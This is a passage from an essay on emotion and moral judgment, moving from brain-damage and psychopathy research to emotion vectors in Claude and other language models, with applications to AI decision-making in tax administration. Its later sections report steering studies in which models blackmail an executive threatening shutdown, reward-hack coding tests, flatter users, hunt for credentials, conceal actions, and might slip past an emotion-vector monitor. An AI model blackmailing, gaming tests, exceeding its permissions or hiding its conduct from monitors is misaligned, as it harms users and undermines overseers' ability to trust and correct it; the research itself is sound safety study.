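Other researchers have confirmed the basic result. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* lists ten studies, including this one, that found the same tendency in people with vmPFC damage, frontal head injuries or dementia that affects the frontal lobes. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* (Heinzelmann, Ugazio and Tobler, 2012) describes an experiment in which Moretto and colleagues measured skin responses. Healthy people with stronger responses were less likely to accept the harm, and patients with vmPFC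 damage accepted it without any such response beforehand.

Damage to the hippocampus, which helps people remember events and picture scenes, has the opposite effect. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, found that patients with this damage were more aroused by the dilemmas and less willing to harm one person to save several. Together, these results count against the view that an unconscious "moral grammar" produces the judgment and emotion only follows, because losing emotion should then leave people's answers unchanged.

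The meaning of the patients' answers is less clear. Koenigs and colleagues called them "utilitarian", because utilitarians judge acts by their total effect on everyone's welfare. Kahane and Shackel (2008) objected that the researchers had sorted the dilemmas by how people reacted to them and not by their moral content. A person may agree to push the man because she cares a lot about the other five, or because she doesn't much mind killing him. Gawronski and Ng (2024), in *Beyond Trolleyology*, point out that the usual dilemmas can't separate these motives from each other, or from a general readiness to act, since saving more people nearly always means doing something.

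The patients' behaviour towards others suggests that they cared less about the victim. *Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Is Critical for Helping Others Who Are Suffering* (2018) reports that patients with this damage gave less money to a suffering person than other people did. *Economic Games Quantify Diminished Sense of Guilt* used the formula for disliking unequal shares, in which β measures the dislike of being ahead. Its six patients gave away less, were less trustworthy and had an unusually low β. But they predicted other people's behaviour normally, so they seem to have understood how people usually treat one another.

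Patients with vmPFC damage are also more lenient towards failed attempts to do harm, even attempted murder, according to *Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Judgment of Harmful Intent* (Young, Bechara and colleagues, 2010). When a poisoning fails, nobody suffers, so there is only the intention to react to. An official with the same difficulty might be too lenient with someone who invented a hospital stay but deceived nobody.

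### Why the same patients refuse unfair offers

*Irrational economic decision-making after ventromedial prefrontal damage* (Koenigs and Tranel, 2007) reports that patients with vmPFC damage refused low offers in the ultimatum game more often than comparison groups did. Each participant received offers from 22 people who had $10 to divide, and the difference appeared at offers of $3, $2 and $1. If the damage simply reduced emotion, patients should have behaved more like *Homo economicus* and accepted these offers.

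To explain the two results, Koenigs and colleagues propose that the damage weakens compassion and guilt but also makes it harder to control anger at a direct provocation. An imaginary man on a bridge calls for compassion, while a stranger who keeps $9 and offers $1 provokes anger. Frith and Singer (2008), in *The role of social cognition in decision making*, also point to the difference between hypothetical judgments and decisions with real stakes.

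Hu and Jiang (2014), in *An emotion regulation role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in moral judgment*, suggest how one region could have both effects. They propose that the vmPFC compares an option with a moral principle such as "do not kill" and helps to produce an aversion to the option. It also helps people to reconsider existing feelings in light of their goals. Without it, a patient would feel little aversion to pushing the man, but a low offer would still annoy her, and she would be less able to calm down by thinking of the money.

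*Reward and Social Valuation Deficits Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Damage* (Moretti, Dragone and di Pellegrino) tested whether anger was responsible. Seven patients, six people with other brain damage and 14 healthy people responded to offers of a share of €10. In one version of the game, they saw the offer on a screen and would receive the money later. In another, the proposer also handed them the cash in an envelope. In a third, a computer generated the offers at random.

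The patients refused many more unfair offers than healthy people did when the money was only a number on a screen. When the money was in the envelope, the difference disappeared. Healthy people refused fewer unfair offers from the computer than from a person, but the patients refused both about equally often.

These results don't fit the anger explanation well. The patients reported no more anger than other people, and in the five whose skin responses the researchers measured, unfair offers did not produce the extra arousal seen in healthy people. Moretti and colleagues conclude that the patients placed too little value on money they couldn't yet see. They may have refused €2 because a future €2 meant little to them, rather than because they felt especially insulted. Seeing the money might also have helped angry patients control themselves, as Hu and Jiang's theory allows, but that doesn't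 explain why they refused the computer's offers so often. The experiment doesn't establish whether the patients needed to see the money or to get it immediately, because the envelope changed both.

A weak sense of value could make choices less stable without making them irrational. Yu, Dana and Kable (2022), in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, had people choose repeatedly between artworks, chocolate bars and gambles. People with ventromedial frontal damage made more variable choices, but their underlying preferences were consistent, so someone who generally preferred A to B and B to C also preferred A to C.

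### Better bets after brain damage

Brain damage in this area can even remove some common mistakes. In *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making* (Manohar, Lockwood and colleagues, 2021), people repeatedly chose one of two coloured squares and bet on whether it would win. Each colour had a 30% or 70% chance of winning, and these chances changed about every twelve rounds. The size of the bet should have depended only on how likely the chosen colour was to win, but in healthy people it also depended on the size of their last bet and on how good the other colour looked.

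Sixteen patients with damage on one side of the medial prefrontal cortex, the area around and above the vmPFC, showed less of both biases. However, they didn't win more money than healthy people. They averaged £8.24 and healthy people £13.97, a small difference compared with the spread within each group. MJ, a man with vmPFC damage on both sides, won £114, more than anyone else in the study. He didn't pick the winning colour significantly more often than others, but he bet more when his chances were good.

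This success did not carry over to the rest of his life. MJ could take more than half an hour to choose from a restaurant menu, and he sometimes lost his temper for up to an hour over very little. The betting game, with its two colours and running total, gives him the comparison that he has trouble making for himself at a restaurant. His winnings don't show that officials or machines judge people better without emotion.

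### What psychopaths know about right and wrong

The patients in most of these studies had grown up with ordinary feelings and lost some of them as adults. In psychopathy, the lack of guilt and empathy often begins in childhood. If children need those feelings to learn what morality is, adults with psychopathy should understand morality poorly.

In 1995, the psychologist James Blair gave psychopathic offenders a task designed for children. Even three-year-olds tend to say that talking in class would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but that hitting would still be wrong. Psychologists call talking in class a conventional transgression and hitting a moral one. Blair found that the offenders did not reliably make this distinction. He argued that someone unmoved by other people's distress has no special reason to object to hitting.

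But Levy (2013) explains in *Psychopaths and blame* that the offenders tended to say all the acts would be wrong whatever anyone in authority allowed. People who saw morality as mere convention should have said that the acts would be acceptable if an authority allowed them. Blair suggested that the offenders answered as they did to seem reformed, in the hope of early release. Later studies have only partly confirmed his finding. In one, young people with high psychopathy scores could tell the two kinds of transgression apart, though they didn't reliably do so by asking whether an authority could permit the act.

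Eyal Aharoni and colleagues removed the incentive to condemn everything by telling offenders that exactly half of the acts on a list were wrong regardless of the rules. When the offenders sorted the list, their overall psychopathy scores did not predict their accuracy.

Levy replies that this version asked offenders to predict what most people would think. An anthropologist can learn which acts a society condemns without condemning them herself. Intelligence explained 54% of the variation in the offenders' scores, as one would expect if they were working out a pattern in other people's views. Offenders with more severe emotional deficits also did worse. Levy thinks psychopaths know the moral rules but don't believe them, and he predicts they would admit this if they had nothing to gain by hiding it.

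The overall difference in moral judgment is small. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. A positive correlation meant that people with more psychopathic traits gave more unusual answers:

| Studies included | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| All | 0.14 |
| Dilemmas about sacrificing one person for others | 0.16 |
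| Tests of moral reasoning | 0.10 |
| Published results only | 0.18 |
| Unpublished results only | 0.03 |

A correlation of 0.14 means that psychopathy accounts for about 2% of the variation in answers. This may be an overestimate, because the unpublished studies found almost no correlation. However, the difference between published and unpublished results fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). Results ranged from −0.41 to 0.67 across studies, so the average may hide real effects in some tests or groups.

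In a separate analysis, Marshall and colleagues found that people with more psychopathic traits gave less moral importance to avoiding harm (−0.26) and to fairness (−0.17). This is a difference in what they care about, and it doesn't mean they misunderstand what other people consider wrong.

How researchers word the question may explain some of the disagreement. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, gave ten moral dilemmas to 102 French students. In one, deadly fumes are spreading towards 53 hospital patients, and the student can divert the fumes to a room where one patient is asleep. The students said whether this would be acceptable and whether they would do it.

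Students with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say they would sacrifice the one patient (p = 0.048), but no more likely to call doing so acceptable (p = 0.945). The link with choice was stronger for traits such as coldness and manipulation than for antisocial behaviour. For every ten extra points on the part of the questionnaire covering traits such as coldness and manipulation, the odds of choosing the sacrifice rose by about half.

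The evidence for a difference between choice and judgment is weaker than it looks from these figures. The overall result for choice only just reached significance, and Tassy and colleagues did not report a direct test of whether the two questions gave different results. The students were mostly women with ordinary levels of psychopathic traits, and their choices were hypothetical.

Koenigs and colleagues described their findings on brain damage as findings about moral judgment, but they asked patients "Would you…?", so the patients may have differed from other people mainly in what they were prepared to do. But damage to the vmPFC does seem to affect judgment in at least some cases, since the patients who were lenient about attempted murder were judging what other people had done.

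A newer method varies the dilemmas to find out what people are responding to. In some versions acting breaks a moral norm, and in others the norm requires action. The versions also differ in whether acting does more good than harm. *Psychopathy and Moral-Dilemma Judgment* used this method in a preregistered study of 443 people and found that those with more psychopathic traits gave less weight to moral norms. Unusual concern for the others is therefore unlikely to be why they choose to sacrifice one person. But the sample dilemmas in Gawronski and Ng's review ask "Would you…?", so this method too may measure choice more than judgment.

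Psychopathy may also affect only some moral judgments. In *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, Cardinale and Marsh (2015) asked 40 people how acceptable it would be to say things such as "You better watch your back". Those with more psychopathic traits found frightening statements more acceptable (a correlation of 0.35), but the traits were not clearly related to how much people cared about harm in general. Two further experiments, which separated fear from physical injury, gave similar results. The samples were small, but a plausible explanation is that psychopathic people can recognise fear without seeing what is so bad about it. One psychopathic sex offender knew that his victims were frightened but, when asked about their fear, said, "I've been frightened myself, and it wasn't unpleasant".

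### Whether moral judgment needs feeling

Philosophers disagree about what these cases imply. Sentimentalists hold that moral judgment depends on emotion, a view Heinzelmann and colleagues trace to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. Rationalists hold that moral judgment depends mainly on reasoning.

Jesse Prinz defends a strong form of sentimentalism in *The Emotional Construction of Morals* (2007). He argues that to think stealing is wrong is to be disposed to feel emotions such as anger or guilt about it. On his view, a psychopath who says that stealing is wrong but has no such disposition is using the word "wrong" without making a moral judgment.

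Shaun Nichols's more moderate theory, in *Sentimental Rules* (2004), is that ordinary moral judgment combines knowledge of rules with feelings about what the rules forbid. He argues that these feelings make some rules seem to hold even when someone in authority permits breaking them. In one of his experiments, people tended to say that it would be wrong for a dinner guest to spit in his water before drinking it, even if the host allowed it and although it harms nobody. Disgust seems to have led them to treat a rule of etiquette more like a moral rule.

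Blair's original finding was good evidence for Nichols, so the failure to fully confirm it weakens his case. Prinz can explain the small correlations by saying psychopaths have learned to give normal answers. That may be true, but it makes his theory hard to test with questionnaires, because a normal answer would never count against it.

Jeanette Kennett (2002) defends the rationalist side by comparing psychopaths with autistic people. She argues that some autistic people have trouble with empathy but are highly conscientious, because they recognise that other people's interests give them reasons to act. In her view, psychopaths respond poorly to reasons of all kinds, including reasons to protect their own future, and often ruin their own plans on impulse. Her critics reply that many autistic people find it hard to tell what others feel but care a great deal once they know. If so, their conscientiousness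 may depend on feeling.

Joshua May, in *Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind* (2018), argues that even quick moral judgments come mostly from unconscious reasoning about things like harm and intention. The small average correlation for psychopathy supports him. The brain-damage results are harder for him to explain, because the patients reasoned normally but gave unusual answers to difficult dilemmas. A rationalist can reply that the vmPFC does more than produce emotion, as the experiment with cash in envelopes suggests.

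The evidence fits neither side's strongest claims. People with little guilt or empathy can identify most wrongs, which counts against the view that emotion is the source of all moral knowledge. But emotion does seem to affect how much weight people give a victim when rules conflict, and whether they act on what they know.

Feelings may matter more for learning right from wrong than for remembering it. In 1999, Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults who had suffered prefrontal damage before 16 months of age. Both lied, stole and showed little remorse. Unlike most patients injured as adults, they also reasoned about moral problems at the level of young children. Two cases can't settle the matter, but they suggest that people injured later in life may be relying on lessons they learned with the help of feelings they no longer have.

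### From damaged brains to machines

A language model learns about morality from text written mostly by people who had ordinary feelings, so it could acquire the rules without having the emotions that children may need to learn them. In this respect it resembles a patient injured as an adult more than one injured in infancy. Whether learning rules this way amounts to moral understanding is a separate philosophical question.

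The human cases give a reason not to rely on a system's answers about right and wrong. Psychopathic traits seem to affect people's choices more than their judgments, and some of Bechara's patients chose decks they knew were bad. Language models have also announced one move in a game and then made another. A tax authority testing a system should therefore give it realistic case files and look at its decisions, as well as asking it what counts as a reasonable excuse. Some of the files should involve two conflicting rules, because patients with vmPFC damage answered the easy cases normally.

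But these cases do not show that a system built without feeling must fail. Removing the fuel tank stops a petrol car, but that does not show that an electric car needs one. Damage to the vmPFC likewise removes a signal on which the rest of the brain relies. Damasio's patient could not settle on a date because nothing else in his brain took over to end the comparison. An appointment program could choose the first free date, and HMRC's computer can send a £100 notice without such a signal.

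Brain damage also rarely impairs only one ability. Patients with vmPFC damage may have weaker compassion, less interest in future money and difficulty changing a preference, and researchers can't always tell which of these caused a particular decision. A machine's lack of emotion is therefore little reason to expect it to make the same mistakes as these patients. A system could value next month's outcome correctly and still give too little weight to a taxpayer's illness. Researchers would have to test for each problem separately, and in language models they could also look for internal representations of value.

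The evidence from these patients also does not establish that the missing signal has to be a feeling. In the experiment by Moretti and colleagues, the patients said that unfair offers from a computer made them less angry than unfair offers from a person, just as healthy people did. Yet they refused both about equally often. Their reported anger was normal but no longer seemed to influence their decisions. If those reports were accurate, having the feeling was not enough, and a machine would need something that changed its decisions. But the patients rated their anger only after each session, and may have reported the anger they thought the offers deserved.

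## Emotion representations inside language models

Language models allow cleaner experiments than brain injuries do, because researchers can strengthen or weaken a single internal representation, run the same case again and see what changes. Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, did this with emotion vectors they had found in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Finding guilt in a list of numbers

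The model represents each word or piece of a word it reads or writes as long lists of numbers, one for each layer of processing. To find the pattern in these numbers that corresponds to guilt, the researchers first had Claude write 1,200 short stories about characters who felt guilty, twelve on each of 100 topics. In one topic, a neighbour wants to install a fence, and in another, a coach has to cut a player from the team. The stories could not contain the word "guilty" or any direct synonym, so they had to convey the emotion through what the characters did, said and thought. The researchers did the same for 170 other emotion words, including "resentful", "indignant" and "compassionate".

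They then ran the stories through the model and averaged its activity for each emotion, skipping the opening words because the emotion might not be clear yet. They subtracted the average across all the emotions from the average for guilt, which left a vector for what was distinctive about guilt. Finally, they removed from the vectors the main patterns of variation in the model's activity during conversations with no emotional content, because those patterns probably had nothing to do with emotion.

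Suppose the model's activity consisted of only two numbers. If they average 4 and 7 in the guilty stories but 3 and 2 across all the emotions, the difference is 1 and 5. If the first number also varies a lot in neutral conversations, the last step discards it, which leaves a guilt vector of 0 and 5. A new text activates this vector if it raises the second number. Steering towards guilt means adding to the second number while the model runs, and steering away means subtracting from it. A steering strength of 0.05 means the change is one-twentieth the usual size of the model's activity.

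The vectors passed several checks. In a large collection of other documents and chats, the passages that activated each vector most strongly expressed the matching emotion. The vectors also responded to situations that only implied an emotion, so they don't just respond to emotional words. In one test, a user says he feels great because he has just taken some Tylenol and his pain is gone. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 milligrams to a life-threatening 8,000, the "terrified" vector became more active, although the user still sounded cheerful.

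Similar emotions have similar vectors. The dimension along which the vectors vary most correlates with how pleasant people rate the emotions (a correlation of 0.81). Sofroniew and colleagues consider this unsurprising, since the emotion words alone might show the same pattern. When they sorted the vectors into ten clusters, the moral emotions did not form a cluster of their own. "Resentful" and "indignant" were in a cluster with "grumpy" and "stubborn", and "guilty" was in one with "lonely" and "nostalgic".

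### What Claude prefers

The researchers next tested whether the vectors influence choices. They listed 64 activities and asked Claude to choose between each pair in both orders, for a total of 4,032 questions. They used the answers to give each activity an Elo score, the rating used in chess. On the usual scale, two activities with equal scores each win half the time, and a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583.

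Claude tended to prefer activities that activated the "blissful" vector (a correlation of 0.71) and to avoid those that activated "hostile" (−0.74). Steering confirmed that the vectors affected its choices. Adding "blissful" while the model read an activity raised the activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. An activity that had won half its comparisons would win about 77% of them with "blissful" added, or 15% with "hostile". These changes are large when two activities have similar scores, but raising fraud's score by 212 points would still leave it far below that of formatting tables.

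Steering may have raised some scores by making the model misread the options rather than like them more. The researchers steered at a strength of 0.5, ten times the strength used for most of their misconduct results. When they added "blissful" at that strength and asked Claude to describe defrauding the elderly, it wrote about brightening someone's day and seemed to have lost track of the activity.

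The link with pleasantness was also weaker in a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) discusses the model's system card, the developer's report on its abilities and safety. Tasks that the models preferred tended to activate vectors for high-energy emotions (correlations of 0.35 to 0.43), but not consistently those for pleasant ones (−0.14 to 0.22). Anthropic concluded that the vectors reflected engagement more than enjoyment.

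### Blackmail, cheating and flattery

The best-known results concern misconduct. In one test, Claude plays Alex, a company's AI assistant. Alex learns from company emails that an executive is having an affair and will wipe Alex in seven minutes. The researchers used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the finished version too often recognised the situation as a test and never blackmailed the executive.

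Another test measured reward hacking, which means passing the test for a task without really doing the task. Claude had to write a program that added up lists of numbers faster than any honest method could. The test lists happened to be evenly spaced, so a program could pass by applying a shortcut formula that would give wrong answers for other lists. Steering at a strength of 0.05 had these effects:

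| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating on the adding task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |

Across seven programming tasks of this kind, the model cheated about 5% of the time when researchers steered it strongly away from "desperate" and about 70% of the time when they steered it strongly towards "desperate". Steering with "calm" had the opposite effect, and cheating fell from about 65% with strong steering away from it to about 10% with strong steering towards it.

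When the "calm" representation was suppressed, the model's reasoning looked frantic, full of capital letters and talk of cheating. When the "desperate" representation was added, the model cheated on the adding task, but its prose stayed composed. A supervisor checking the text for signs of stress would have caught only the first case.

The third test was for sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. Adding "calm", which had prevented blackmail, made Claude more sycophantic, as did adding "happy" or "loving". Suppressing these emotions made it harsher. Sofroniew and colleagues note that many other representations presumably also contribute to all these behaviours.

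### More anger does not mean steadily worse conduct

Steering the model slightly toward anger increased blackmail, which peaked at a strength of about 0.025 and then declined. At a strength of 0.1, the model told the whole company about the affair instead of using the secret as a threat. The researchers did not count this as blackmail, so the measured rate fell even though the model's conduct was arguably worse. This result also fits badly with the theory that anger makes threats effective, because the model revealed its only leverage when steered most strongly toward anger.

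The "angry" vector was also active when Claude considered a request to get more money out of young, low-income players of a gambling-like game, and when it refused to help design features to addict children. A decent person would feel indignant in such cases. But these are correlations, so the vector may have played no part in the refusals.

Claude reacted differently to wrongs against others and insults to itself. When users described a swindled grandmother or a beaten child, it disapproved openly. When they called it useless, it answered calmly, and a separate "anger deflection" vector became active. This vector is generally active when someone has reason to be angry but doesn't show it, for example by saying "I am not angry". Adding the vector had little effect on blackmail, and Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that it represents the act of not expressing anger rather than anger itself.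 These findings count against reading its activity as hidden resentment. On the surface, Claude behaves like someone with indignation but no resentment, the reverse of Strawson's moral solipsist.

Penalties are a more direct test for a system that governs people. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) had language models rate blame and punishment in criminal and civil cases. One of them, Qwen3, assigned harsher punishments when the researchers steered it towards anger, as people do when an experimenter has made them angry. The effect is weaker in people who have been told they will have to account for their decision. If the same is true of models, requiring them to give reasons might reduce the influence of anger as well as help the person punished to appeal.

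### Guilt before and after the act

The discussion of blackmail, cheating and sycophancy includes no rates for guilt, so the evidence about guilt is more scattered. Some of it suggests that language models can express guilt without having done anything wrong. When the researchers steered Claude towards guilt and greeted it with "Hi, Claude", it confessed, in a muddled way, to having disclosed information on its training. This shows that Claude could confess without judging that anything had gone wrong, but not that it would confess without steering, which forces the representation on the model.

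Another experiment used vectors for the emotions of the other person in the conversation. Adding the vector for that person's anger made Claude apologise. Among the vectors for Claude's own emotions, the most similar to this one included "sorry", "guilty" and "docile". Apologising because someone is angry is different from apologising because you harmed them. If an AI tax official worked this way, a furious taxpayer with a bad excuse might get an apology, while the woman in hospital, who was too ill to complain, would not. However, the similarity between the vectors comes from dialogues that Claude wrote, so it may partly reflect how Claude expects such conversations to go.

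Anthropic found a representation closer to guilt in early versions of Mythos Preview. Its researchers used "features", internal patterns that they extract automatically and then label by what activates them. In one episode, the model had to delete some files but lacked the tool to do so. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active as the model considered emptying the files instead, and it emptied them anyway. This was hardly a serious wrong, since the tool was missing by accident and the workaround succeeded, but it shows that the representation can be active without stopping the act.

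A second experiment suggests that the effect depends on how strongly a feature is amplified. The model had been asked to submit some code but lacked the necessary credentials, so it searched the computer's memory for them. When the researchers strongly amplified a feature for "unsafe and risky code", the model refused to continue. In some other settings, moderate amplification made misconduct more common, and only stronger amplification led to refusals. Anthropic suggests that a weak signal mainly brings the forbidden idea to mind, while a strong one triggers a "guilt/refusal circuit".

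"Guilt" may be too strong a word here. The three emotion vectors most similar to the unsafe-code feature were "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", and even these were only slightly similar (0.13, where 1 means the same direction). The experiment also concerns holding back from an act, and neither experiment tested whether the model would try to repair any damage afterwards.

### Compassion and its cost

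In the steering results, the vector closest to compassion is "loving". It became more active just before Claude answered people who were frightened, bereaved or bored, which suggests that the model prepares a caring reply almost regardless of what the person feels. Strengthening the vector did not improve the replies. One user believed that his paintings predicted disasters and had become afraid to paint. Without steering, Claude politely explained why coincidences can look like predictions and suggested talking to someone about the anxiety. With "loving" added, it told him that his art connected past, present and future, and encouraged him to paint with hope. With "loving" suppressed, it rejected the belief more bluntly and left out the reassurance.

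A compassionate person would have wanted to relieve the man's fear, and agreeing with his delusion probably wouldn't do that for long. The vector seems to represent warmth towards the person in the conversation more than concern for their welfare. It may also leave out concern for people outside the conversation, such as the taxpayers who filed on time.

*Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) studied how emotions in the text of moral scenarios affect models' judgments. Compassion had the largest effect of the positive emotions and made the conduct seem more acceptable, while anger and disgust made it seem less acceptable. In most of the models, negative emotions had less predictable effects than positive ones. This influence may be legitimate, because an emotion in a story can be evidence. For example, a narrator who feels relieved may have known he was doing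 something wrong.

A model can also sound kinder without acting kinder. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) steered a model towards forgiveness in several economic games. A second model rated its answers as more forgiving in every game. But the steered model's choices became less forgiving in a trust game after a betrayal, a costly punishment game and a game about choosing partners. If an authority used this method to make its system more merciful, the system might write gentler letters but impose harsher penalties.

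### Whether the emotions last

People can stay resentful for years if nobody apologises, and guilt can bother them until they make amends. Sofroniew and colleagues found no evidence that Claude has lasting states like these. The emotion vectors mostly reflect the emotion relevant to the words the model is about to produce. While the model reads a user's message, they tend to represent the user's emotion, and they switch when the reply begins. If a text describes one calm friend and one nervous friend, the matching vector becomes active again when the text returns to each friend.

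The researchers also looked directly for a lasting emotional state. They generated dialogues in which a character felt one emotion but hid it, discussed something neutral, or told a story about someone else. They trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's activity which of 15 emotions the character felt. It was right 39% of the time when the topic was neutral and 71% to 83% of the time in the other conditions, compared with about 7% for guessing. However, the classifier had probably learned quirks of the generated dialogues rather than a hidden mood, since the passages that activated it most in ordinary documents had little to do with emotion.

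A lasting state might still exist in a form that these methods don't detect. The model can also stay consistent without one, because it has access to everything earlier in the conversation each time it produces a word. An insult on the first page can therefore affect a reply on the tenth without any anger in between. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that persistence may be the wrong requirement for an emotion in such a system.

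Resentment and guilt, though, are useful largely because they persist. An official who realises on Friday that she fined the wrong person may still feel uncomfortable about it on Monday, and that discomfort leads her to reopen the file. A language model can react to the mistake only while the mistake is in the text it is processing. Nothing in the model keeps working towards a remedy after the conversation ends, so somebody has to keep the case open and return it to the model or a human official.

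It is also an advantage that a model's irritation with a rude taxpayer will not carry over to the next person's file if each file starts a new conversation. If an authority instead ran a hundred files through one long conversation, earlier cases could influence later ones.

### The same vectors in other models

Outside researchers cannot examine Claude's internal workings, but several have repeated parts of the study on models whose weights are public. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) found that pleasantness also organises the emotion vectors of Apertus-8B (correlations of up to 0.76) and Gemma-4-E4B (up to 0.83). Hong's *Reproduction Report (Part 1)* (2026) confirmed that the vectors in Llama 3.1 8B respond to implied emotions, change with quantities such as a dose, and correlate with the model's preferences.

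Even very small models have emotion vectors. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) describes using them to change the behaviour of models with between 124 million and 3 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Side effects included one model switching to Chinese and another to emoji.

*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) tested whether steering changes only what it is supposed to change. In models that interpret images, steering changed the emotion they identified in 47% of photographs of faces but the gender in only 2%. Steering with random directions of the same size had almost no effect on the emotions they identified, so disturbing the models was not enough to explain the changes.

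These results make it unlikely that only Claude has emotion vectors. They give much weaker support to the findings about misconduct, because recognising a sad face or preferring a pleasant activity is very different from deciding whether to blackmail someone.

### Emotions, concepts or situations

Sofroniew and colleagues interpret the vectors as human psychology borrowed from the training text. The same method could find vectors for hunger or tiredness, so they do not claim that emotions are special in this respect. They also acknowledge that some vectors may partly reflect the settings of the stories.

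Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, think the study found concepts of emotions, not functional emotions. Their first objection is that in people, the same emotion produces different brain activity on different occasions, whereas the study presents one consistent pattern for each emotion. This is a fair warning about the method, because averaging 1,200 stories will always produce a single vector, however much the stories differ. Their second objection is that emotions reorganise how a person thinks. Fear, for example, narrows attention and speeds up decisions, and these changes last for a while. In the study, they see only a change in what Claude writes.

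The experiments on Mythos Preview partly answer the second objection. Anthropic took transcripts in which the model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files, cut them off just before the act, and let the model continue. Steering the model towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made it less likely to stop and think first and more likely to take the destructive action. Steering it towards frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. This shift between deliberating and acting at once is close to the kind of change that Goldenberg and Gross ask for, but it does not meet their demand for a lasting change, since the researchers supplied the emotion from outside.

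Peiris suggests instead that the vectors track situations. People use emotional language to describe having no options left, so a representation of that situation would resemble desperation even if it weren't. Luo Lab, a neuroscience group at Stanford, similarly describes emotions as a compact vocabulary for situations as well as feelings and behaviour. Peiris points out that "perfectionist", a personality trait, reduced destructive acts as paranoia did. Both may simply put the model in a situation that calls for care.

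Some of Peiris's other evidence is less convincing. When Mythos Preview attempted an impossible proof, the "desperate" vector rose as the model struggled, and "hopeful" and "satisfied" rose as it presented a wrong answer. Peiris finds this hard to explain if the vectors represent emotions, because the model had achieved nothing. But people are often pleased with wrong answers. Peiris also argues that if desperation caused the cheating, the cheating should have looked desperate, though people can hide desperation.

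A better test would use the episodes in which Mythos Preview concealed what it had done. Peiris notes that for those episodes the system card reports the activity of features for concealment and avoiding suspicion, but not of emotion vectors. If the emotion vectors stayed flat during the concealment, something other than emotion would be causing the behaviour.

Adding one of the vectors more than tripled the rate of blackmail, so they can do harm even if they are "mere concepts". Anyone who uses such a model to make decisions has to account for that influence, whichever description is right. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) similarly accepts that the vectors influence behaviour but denies that they are complete artificial emotions.

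### Damping emotions, training them or watching them

The Mythos Preview results are a strong reason for developers not to make their models as calm as possible, even though the blackmail results might suggest doing so. In Mythos Preview, "peaceful" and "relaxed" led to more damage, and unpleasant emotions led to more caution. The two findings don't contradict each other, because the models and tasks were different, but one test isn't enough to label an emotion safe. Even within the blackmail test, adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, while suppressing "nervous" increased it and left the model with few moral doubts.

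Ordinary training already changes these representations. Sofroniew and colleagues compared Sonnet 4.5 before and after the training that turned it into an assistant, using prompts that included flattery and questions about being shut down. Just before the model answered, "compassionate" was more active after training, "resentful" and "indignant" were less active, and "guilty" had hardly changed. The biggest increases were in "brooding" and "gloomy". These changes look like a side effect of teaching the model to be measured and not to flatter people.

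Penalising a model for expressing anger or distress might teach it to hide the expression while the representation still influenced its decisions. Sofroniew and colleagues worry that the model could then learn to conceal other things too. They suggest aiming for a balance, like that of a trusted adviser who disagrees kindly, and choosing training texts that show people handling their emotions well, but say they are very unsure what works best.

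Monitoring is the easiest of their proposals to apply to public decisions. An authority could measure the "angry" and "desperate" vectors while its system worked on each file, and send the file to a human official if either rose unusually high. Peiris's objection applies here, because the monitor might miss a system that was calmly hiding a mistake. It would also raise false alarms, since the vectors respond to the emotions of people in the text, and a desperate taxpayer's letter alone would activate "desperate". The authority could reduce these by measuring only while the system wrote its decision. It could also rerun a file with anger steered up and down, and review any penalty that changed.

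## Sympathy and rule-following in human and AI judges

An authority that can steer its AI system towards warmth or anger must first decide how much a person's hardship should affect the outcome. Human judges face the same choice, and researchers have given some of the same cases to both judges and language models.

### What sympathy adds to a rule

A rule covers only a few facts, chosen in advance. HMRC's test is whether the taxpayer put things right without unreasonable delay after her excuse ended. Suppose the woman in hospital went home on 10 February but did not file until 10 March. Her letter mentions in passing that her husband has dementia and that his carer quit while she was away. An official who reads the letter only for dates will find a month's delay, but a sympathetic official may wonder what that month was like and telephone her to ask.

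Sympathy here draws the official's attention to a fact that the test doesn't mention. It also gives the official a reason to be lenient, either by calling the delay reasonable or by finding "special circumstances". But it doesn't settle the case, because leniency must also be fair to other people with sick relatives who filed on time.

Equity means departing from a rule because applying it to a particular case would be unjust. Formalism means deciding by the legal rule alone, however appealing the parties or the result may be. *Heart Versus Head* (Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie, 2015) reports that most American judges say they keep their feelings out of their decisions. Elena Kagan told the senators considering her Supreme Court nomination that "it's law all the way down".

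Justice William Brennan was unusual in crediting his opinion in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) to his empathy for welfare recipients who might wrongly lose their benefits. The decision entitled recipients to a hearing before the state stopped paying. Brennan's sympathy led to a rule, so later recipients could get a hearing without finding a sympathetic official.

### Judges and the people they feel for

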